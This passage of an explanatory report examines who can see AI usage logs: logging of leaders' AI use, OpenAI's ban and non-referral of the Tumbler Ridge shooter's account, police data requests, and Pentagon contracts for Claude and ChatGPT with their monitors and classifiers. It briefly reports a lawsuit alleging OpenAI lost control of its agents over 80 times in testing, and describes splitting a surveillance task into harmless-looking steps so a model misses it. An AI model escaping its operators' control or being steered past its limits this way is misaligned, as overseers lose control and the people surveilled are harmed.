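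Comparing the log with the total hours that a data centre's chips ran would be a check that doesn't depend on the engineers' honesty. If the chips ran for a combined million hours in a month and the log accounts for only 900,000, someone has to explain the other 100,000. This would expose a large secret training project, but it would miss a conversation in which a leader plans to get rid of a regulator, because a conversation uses too little computing to show up in the totals.

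Leaders might also stop using the logged system for anything sensitive, as employees do. Losing a useful tool is a drawback for staff, but logging is meant to have this effect on a leader planning a coup. Without the AI, the leader would again have to plan with people, who can refuse to help or tell others.

The logged prompts would often be ambiguous. If a chief executive asks a model how to get a friendlier regulator appointed, that could be ordinary lobbying or the start of something worse, and auditors would find it as hard as employers do to judge intent from a prompt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are also guarding against something that has never happened, while leak searches and dismissals are already taking place. But a logging system would need to exist before a leader had a reason to sabotage it.

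### Steps in this direction

Some rules and promises from 2025 and 2026 are a small step towards such a system. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders normally cannot examine. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Under the final version, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and keeps them confidential, according to the committee analysis. This gives one outside body a description of the risks, but no record of who used a model or for what.

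The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the danger that concerns Forethought. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but according to LawAI it excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft, however large, that a model carries out at a person's direction. An employee who saw a chief executive using a model to hack a competitor could still report the crime under the older rule. But an employee who noticed that engineers had removed the safeguards from only the chief executive's account might have nothing to report, unless this broke the safety framework the law requires the company to publish and follow.

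On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. If the evaluators could read internal usage logs, including those of executives, the arrangement would be close to what Forethought has in mind, though it would still depend on the company's consent. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to retreat from the commitment.

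California has tried to see more of OpenAI's records without the company's consent. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, nobody at OpenAI was reading the relevant records in time. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has the right to contest how much it must hand over. But if the allegations are accurate, California has so far seen only the records OpenAI chose to show it, despite the state's subpoena powers.

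## ChatGPT conversations, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the police

British Columbia has also failed to get records from OpenAI, which refused to give the Canadian province the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people and then herself in the town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months before the attack because of what she wrote to ChatGPT, and had not told the police.

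Van Rootselaar was a private user, so no employer had a copy of her chats. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT and held the logs, and it alone decided whether to tell anyone else about the chats.

### From a conversation to the police

A conversation passes through up to four steps before OpenAI contacts the police.

1. Software flags the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes systems that scan for misuse, including signs that somebody is using ChatGPT to further violence.
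2. A person reviews the account and decides whether the user broke OpenAI's rules.
3. If so, OpenAI can ban the account.
4. OpenAI decides whether to refer the user to the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a small share of cases go to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against set criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

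To ban a user, a reviewer only has to compare the text with the rules, but to refer the user to the police, the reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do, usually from the text alone.

OpenAI treats suicide risk differently from threats to others. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, according to OpenAI in 2025, ChatGPT directs suicidal users to professional help and the company does not call the police. The same person can be both suicidal and a danger to others, as happened in Tumbler Ridge.

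### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first detailed account. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a sign of real violence to come and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders declined.

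The Journal learned of the debate from unnamed people familiar with the matter, the kind of source that OpenAI reportedly tries to trace with its leak search. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the account to the police. A spokeswoman said the account did not meet the company's test of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI also said it weighs the distress that needless police involvement can cause to people and their families.

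After OpenAI banned the account that had worried its staff, Van Rootselaar opened a second one. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company found the second account only after her name became public.

On 10 February she killed two relatives at home and six people at the local school. The police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it.

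That history could support either side of the argument about a referral. Officers who had removed guns before might have gone back to check for more, or they might have added the report to an existing file and done nothing. The police knew about the guns but had not seen the chats, and OpenAI, as far as anyone has shown, did not know about the guns. A referral would have let the police consider both.

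### The apology and the looser test

The public learned of the ban ten days after the attack. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter dated 26 February. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referral more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. She also wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

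Her letter says that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the change may have come before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date but had not received it when it reported on the letter. If the looser test applied by November 2025, OpenAI could have used it to review accounts banned that summer and referred this one to the police about three months before the attack. The letter does not mention such a review.

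In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026) reported that he said in April that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report. The protocols show what reviewers should do, but the institute would have to read some of the cases to learn what they did.

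That month Sam Altman apologised in a letter to the town's newspaper. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

On 21 September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. No court has tested the province's claims, and several go beyond the facts both sides accept.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 | OpenAI confirms it |
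| OpenAI did not tell the police before the attack | OpenAI confirms it |
| Some employees urged leaders to call the police | The Wall Street Journal reports it from unnamed sources |
| The review team recommended a referral and leaders refused | The province alleges it |
| One call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack | The province alleges it |
| ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis | The province alleges it |
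| What Van Rootselaar wrote and what ChatGPT answered | Not public |

The difference between the third and fourth rows looks small but could matter a great deal in court, because leaders who pick a side when their staff disagree are easier to defend than leaders who reject their own review team's recommendation.

OpenAI replied to the province with a short statement, quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The statement calls the attack "an unspeakable tragedy" and promises to work with governments and the police, but does not address the claims. O'Leary's letter comes closest to a defence on the facts. It says that OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning in what it could see in June 2025.

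Early in September, 30 new plaintiffs joined the victims suing OpenAI, bringing the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the American court to dismiss the victims' suits. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

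Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, answers that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. Both sides have a point about the evidence, since the records of the police visits are in Canada but OpenAI presumably holds the record of what a dozen employees said to one another in June 2025.

The chats would help settle whether a careful reader should have seen the danger. Sharma says everyone should ask why OpenAI will not release them. One possible reason is that its policy on government requests normally requires a warrant or an equivalent order for chat content. The province could reply that OpenAI reserves the right to volunteer chats to the police when it thinks a life is at risk, so the limits on disclosure are partly its own choice.

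### People who planned nothing

A looser test will send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. In 2022 The New York Times described something similar. A father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's swollen groin at a nurse's request, so that a doctor could look at it. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated him and found no crime, but Google did not restore his account.

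Violent writing is harder to judge than a photograph, since a novelist and an attacker may ask about the same gun.

As in the search for a leaker, most of the people picked out would be innocent. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT has 500 million users and that in one year 100 of them plan a serious attack and write about it there. The software flags 90 of the planners (90%) and about 500,000 other users (0.1%). Under a strict test, reviewers refer 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users. Under a looser test, they refer 90% and 3%.

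| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 90 × 0.9 = 81 |
| Other users referred | 500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 | 500,000 × 0.03 = 15,000 |
| Chance that a referred user is a planner | 72 ÷ 5,072 = 1.4% | 81 ÷ 15,081 = 0.5% |

The looser test finds nine more planners but also refers 10,000 more people who planned nothing, or about 1,100 for each extra planner. The victims' families might think that is justified, and it might be if two officers ring the bell, talk for ten minutes and leave. It would be much harder to justify if armed officers went to the home of somebody in a mental-health crisis, or if the user lived in a country where the police punish opinions.

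The result depends most on how often reviewers wrongly refer a flagged user. If they did so once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 100, they would refer only 50 innocent people under the strict test, and 59% of their referrals would be correct. Outsiders cannot tell which error rate is closer to the truth, because OpenAI's headline transparency figures do not include its referrals over violence or how many of them came to nothing.

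Hiring more reviewers would help only a little, because they still would not know who owns a gun or whom the police have visited before. A company of OpenAI's size can afford the staff. Spending ten minutes on each of 500,000 flagged accounts would take about 83,000 hours, or the work of about 42 full-time reviewers.

### What Canada proposes

As of 5 December 2026, Canada had not passed a law specifying when chatbot companies must report a dangerous user. Fortune reports that Eby wants a national threshold for reporting. The federal government introduced an online safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026, but it does not require chatbot companies to report such users to the police.

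The bill does require a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody. The chatbot must then direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Software could do this without an employee reading the conversation, so it would intrude less on privacy than a referral to the police, but it would do little to stop a user who doesn't want to talk.

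Companies would also have to file a safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the criteria, "if any", the company uses to decide whether to notify the police. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each, though the public version would leave out the circumstances to protect investigations. Outsiders could then see whether a company refers 50 people a year or 15,000. But the bill does not require companies to report how many of those people turned out to be dangerous, and without that figure nobody can work out how often the reviewers are right.

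MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before a parliamentary committee. Yet a company could comply with the bill as written and still do what OpenAI did in June 2025, as long as its chatbot had also pointed the user to a crisis service. The government might add a reporting duty later, because the bill lets it prescribe further measures by regulation for users who express an intention to kill or injure somebody, and that wording looks broad enough to include calling the police.

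Critics disagree about whether the bill goes too far or not far enough. In The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general says that the law cannot come soon enough but falls short of what the province wanted. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on internet policy, similarly argued that proposals to restrict access to chatbots would not tell companies what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour in a user of any age.

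Others fear too much reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column published soon after the attack, the law professor Michael Geist argued for openness about companies' practices instead of a duty to report (Geist, 2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argues that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also argues that reporting would happen only once harm was close, when safer design might have prevented it. The second objection is weaker in this case, because the warning came eight months before the attack.

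The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, reposted an Epoch Times column which argues that unclear duties and heavy fines would push companies to monitor more chats and report more of them to the police. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. But the bill creates no duty to call the police, and so no fine for failing to, which means any pressure to report would be indirect. Lawsuits put more direct pressure on companies to report. Dozens of people have sued OpenAI for not reporting, while someone it wrongly reported might never find out who sent the police.

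The committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass the House of Commons and the Senate. After that, the government must set up the commission, and the commission must consult the public on its regulations, so the bill is unlikely to bind OpenAI soon.

### When a government asks for chats

OpenAI initiates referrals to the police, but an investigator who already has a suspect can also ask for that person's records. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) sets stricter requirements for records that reveal more.

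| Route | What the police receive | What they need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content request | Metadata about the account, such as name, email address, payment details and transaction history | A subpoena, court order or search warrant | Depends on the document. In the US, prosecutors can often obtain a subpoena without a judge's approval |
| Content request | What the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT answered | A search warrant or equivalent | A judge, who must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |
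| Emergency request | Data needed to prevent a death or serious injury | An explanation of the danger and of why there is no time for a court | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's own referral | Whatever OpenAI chooses to pass on | Nothing, because the police have not asked | OpenAI |

These rules apply to American authorities. Foreign police can sometimes use their own country's legal process, but otherwise they must go through their government to the American courts. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law.

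When a government demands a user's data, OpenAI normally tells the user before handing it over, unless the law forbids this or the warning could be dangerous. The policy does not promise notice when OpenAI makes a referral itself. A fraud suspect whose data a government demands may therefore get more warning than a user OpenAI reports because a short story alarmed a reviewer.

The number of requests is rising quickly.

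| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 29 | 8 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 |

According to the latest figures on OpenAI's page *Trust & transparency*, government requests for non-content data grew about 21-fold in two years, and requests for content about 18-fold. This is partly because ChatGPT gained users and no doubt partly because investigators learned to ask. Requests are still rare relative to the number of users. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for content from all governments together, while police searched the number-plate cameras of Prescott, Arizona, more than 3.8 million times. Chats and number plates are different kinds of evidence, but the need for a warrant to obtain chats surely explains some of the gap.

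In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts, and 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. It granted one of ten emergency requests. In the next half-year, it received 28 emergency requests. These totals exclude secret national security demands because American law allows companies to publish them only as ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249.

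Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 of them, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. American law requires companies to report this material when they find it. A similar duty to report threats of violence could produce a comparable number of reports, each with much more ambiguous evidence.

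### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

OpenAI can only fulfil requests for records it still has, and in 2025 a copyright case made it keep many that it would have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for training ChatGPT on its articles without permission. The newspaper's lawyers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its journalism.

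On 13 May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but the order required it to keep those chats too, although the users had no part in the lawsuit. Business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and those with zero data retention, were exempt. OpenAI called the demand an attack on its users' privacy and appealed, but Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

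In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million chats after removing details that identify the users. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang justified the decision by citing the removal of identifying details and a court order that restricts who may see the material. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026.

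Those protections are real, but software that deletes names and email addresses canneasily miss other details that identify people. The insurance clerk's question in the invented log entry contains no name, yet anyone who worked in that claims department might recognise the manager who ignored two complaints. The order also shows that a court can suspend a supplier's promise to delete data after a set period. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by the end of July, but OpenAI still had it in September, and police could in principle have obtained it with a warrant.

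### Whether people hold back

If users think that a reviewer, a court or the police may read their chats, some will presumably stop typing certain things. The best evidence comes from older technology. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the NSA's surveillance in June 2013. Views dropped suddenly after the news, and the longer trend turned downward. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined 282 Google search terms in 11 countries over the same period and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

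Neither study was an experiment, and other events in 2013 may have influenced what people looked up. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment with 255 participants. She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, then showed them all an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Participants who saw the reminder were generally less willing to voice an opinion they believed to be unpopular.

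These studies cover reading, searching and posting, and using a chatbot may be different. A chatbot replies warmly and asks questions, and many people confide in it although they know that a company stores the conversation. Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT about gun violence for several days, although its rules forbade this.

Referring more conversations to the police could also discourage people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts from writing about them. They may be more likely to stop than people who have decided to act and care little about the consequences. OpenAI would then lose some of its warnings, and the frightened users would lose the chance that ChatGPT suggests a crisis line. OpenAI could look for this effect in its logs by comparing how often users raised these subjects before and after the news of February 2026.

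## Military use of Claude and ChatGPT: whether the supplier can see it

When American soldiers and analysts used Claude on classified networks, Anthropic could not read what they wrote or close their accounts, as OpenAI's staff could with Jesse Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT. The US government and its contractors held whatever logs existed there, and Anthropic relied on a contract to prevent two uses it refused to allow.

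### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on other companies' platforms. Its terms of use were looser than those for the public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

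Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the limits in February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI can combine scattered data, such as the records of people's movements and web browsing that agencies may buy without a warrant, into a picture of anybody's life. He argued more narrowly on weapons, writing that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, but that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence.

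In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept these two. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the limits left a large grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a company over individual uses. The complaint has some merit. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University says that large numbers of lawyers argue over what illegal surveillance of Americans means. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for robot arms control, is less charitable and suggests that the Pentagon wants these uses but would rather not say so.

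On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which shuts a company out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The laws behind the designation are about sabotage. When Congress passed one of these laws in 2018, the examples before it were Kaspersky, a Russian software firm, and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Despite the designation, Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

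### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that once Claude is running in a classified Pentagon system, the company has "no visibility into how it is used". The company also cannot change the model or switch it off.

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or a main contractor.
2. The Pentagon and the cloud provider test it with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run the tests.
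3. The approved copy stays as it is. It does not learn from use, and Anthropic cannot send it updates.
4. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which must pass the same tests.

A monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. So only people working for the organisation that sent the prompts, or for its contractors, could notice a run of high scores.

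Anthropic had an interest in appearing to have no control over Claude, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable the model in the middle of a war. But the government produced no evidence of such control in the California case, and it backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The admission also works against Anthropic, since it means the company cannot tell whether anyone is respecting its two limits.

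### Enforcing a limit without a log

Claude itself might refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version turned down some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix this. So training can restrict a government customer, sometimes one with a good reason for asking. But a model can refuse only what it recognises, and surveillance can be split into tasks that look like office work. Suppose an agency wanted to track 50,000 people who had attended protests. It could ask Claude to tidy a table of phone locations, then to match two lists of addresses, then to write a line about each match, all without mentioning protests or Americans. Someone reading the whole log could see that these tasks together amount to surveillance.

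Anthropic could learn how the military uses Claude if the Pentagon told it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Anthropic says it never asked for such a role. A commander would have good reason to dislike making these calls, and Anthropic would hear only about the uses that the Pentagon chose to declare.

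Anthropic might also hear about a use from somebody else. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir, a defence software company. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Michael's memo justifying the designation counts a question of this kind, during active operations, among the reasons to distrust the company, although asking is the obvious way for a supplier without a log to find out.

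The remaining check is the contract, which is useful even if the supplier cannot verify compliance, because government lawyers read contracts and an insider who objects to an operation can point to the clause it breaks. The Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard over two clauses if its staff felt free to ignore them, although Hegseth also objected on principle to a company holding what he called a veto. But to prove a breach in court, Anthropic would need evidence that only the Pentagon has.

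### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement, and added to it on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", but it argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

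| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On classified systems that Anthropic cannot reach | In the cloud only, not on drones or other devices in the field |
| Automatic checks on use | A monitor scores prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, programs that flag text that seems to break a rule |
| Supplier's staff | Answer questions while the Pentagon tests a model | Engineers with security clearance help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop" |
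| If the government breaks a limit | Anthropic has a contract claim, if it finds out | OpenAI says it could end the contract |

OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". If it works as described, somebody outside the chain of command could notice the three prompts about phone locations, which nobody at Anthropic could do.

But the claim rests on OpenAI's description. OpenAI published several clauses of the contract, and none mentions classifiers, alerts or a right to read prompts. The closest wording requires use consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but does not specify whose. Another clause requires testing of AI in autonomous weapons before deployment, but not during use.

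OpenAI does not say whether an alert goes to its own engineers, Pentagon officials or both. If only cleared staff may see it, they presumably cannot describe it to colleagues without clearance, so OpenAI's leaders might have to decide whether to end a contract over something they are not allowed to know. OpenAI also does not say whether a classifier can block a prompt or only record it, how long anyone keeps the prompts, or who decides when the company and the Pentagon disagree about what a prompt means.

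They could easily read a clause differently, because several depend on facts a classifier cannot detect. The wording added in March bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Software can flag a prompt about an American, but an analyst who came across that American while following a foreign target can say the surveillance was not intentional. The same update excludes the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement. That exclusion probably does more to prevent domestic surveillance than the word "intentionally".

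OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bans AI from independently directing weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. In the published clauses, the directive on testing weapons is dated January 2023, but the requirement for human control has no date.

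OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon from the cloud, since such a weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument does not rule out a cloud model that suggests targets for a person to approve. Asaro points to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli military systems that reportedly use AI to produce very long target lists. These systems fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons because a person signs off on each strike, even though the software does most of the target selection.

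### Why a state might refuse to be watched

Michael's four-page memo warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". This was wrong about Claude on a classified network, because Anthropic controls nothing there. A better argument is that military planning comes to depend on a model, the military wants the next version as soon as it exists, and only the supplier can train it. Tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so if the supplier has publicly objected to some lawful uses, the Pentagon has to wonder whether the next model will refuse them.

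At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic accepts in its own brief that it can influence its models before delivery, which leaves room for this worry. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that uncertainty alone is a burden when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. The statement comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon in the case.

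Letting the supplier read military planners' prompts could also compromise secrecy. The prompts would show what the planners know, what they intend and what they are unsure about, and each additional reader could leak them or attract spies. Even a contractor with a clearance can leak, as Reality Winner did.

If applied consistently, though, the argument about interference counts more heavily against OpenAI, which says it runs and updates software on a live military system. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic. Anthropic replies that a real saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet.

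The Pentagon also conflates watching a system with being able to change it. Someone with a read-only copy of the log could discover a breach but could not stop a mission. An inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff could hold that copy instead of the supplier. So could several independent log holders, as Forethought proposes for the leaders of AI companies. Any of them would still be a risk to secrecy, but governments already accept that risk when they let inspectors into classified programmes.

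### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. She saw no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the Pentagon's file did not explain why its own tests would fail to catch hidden changes. She also pointed to an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

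The appeals court in Washington had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

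Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Another passage describes "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Both fears concern what Anthropic builds into a model before handing it over, so evidence that the company has no access afterwards does little to answer them. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the supply chain risk designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented.

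The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how much support a fear of interference needs. Lin wanted some reason to believe that Anthropic would interfere. The majority in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic could shape the model and had refused to drop its limits. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier with firm views about military use could be a supply-chain risk.

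Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Neither case was about who may read military prompts, but a supplier thinking of asking for that right has probably noticed what happened to Anthropic after it asked for less.

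### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, so the military was still using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

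Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. This fits what Anthropic had told the court in April. Anthropic cannot show that Claude was blameless, or identify any mistake it made and correct it in the next model. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, but outsiders cannot check this.

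The military also says that people make the final calls, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. The pace makes it worth asking what those calls involved:

24 hours ÷ 1,000 targets = one target every 86 seconds

If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The real number of teams is not public, and planners may have checked many targets months before. A log would show which of these is closest to the truth. To reconstruct what AI did in the Minab strike, an investigator would need four records:

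- the target's entry in Maven, with the dates of the images and reports behind it;
- any prompts about the target, and Claude's answers;
- the warnings, and who dismissed them;
- the name of whoever approved the strike, and how long they had the entry open.

With these four records, an investigator could distinguish between explanations that look identical from outside. Claude might have summarised an old report accurately, in which case the fault lay with whoever failed to update it. It might have dropped a line saying that the building was now a school. Or the entry might have been right, and a tired officer might have approved it without reading it. The Pentagon should be able to assemble whatever records exist, perhaps with Palantir's help, but both would face the consequences of the findings. Anthropic holds none of the four records.

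An approval log can also put the officer it names at risk. It attributes the decision to the officer who clicked, but the order to strike 1,000 targets in a day came from higher up and may be recorded in a different file or not at all. If investigators read only the approval log, they could blame a captain for taking 90 seconds over a decision when someone else had allowed no more time than that.

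## China's logging rules and the police account OpenAI exposed

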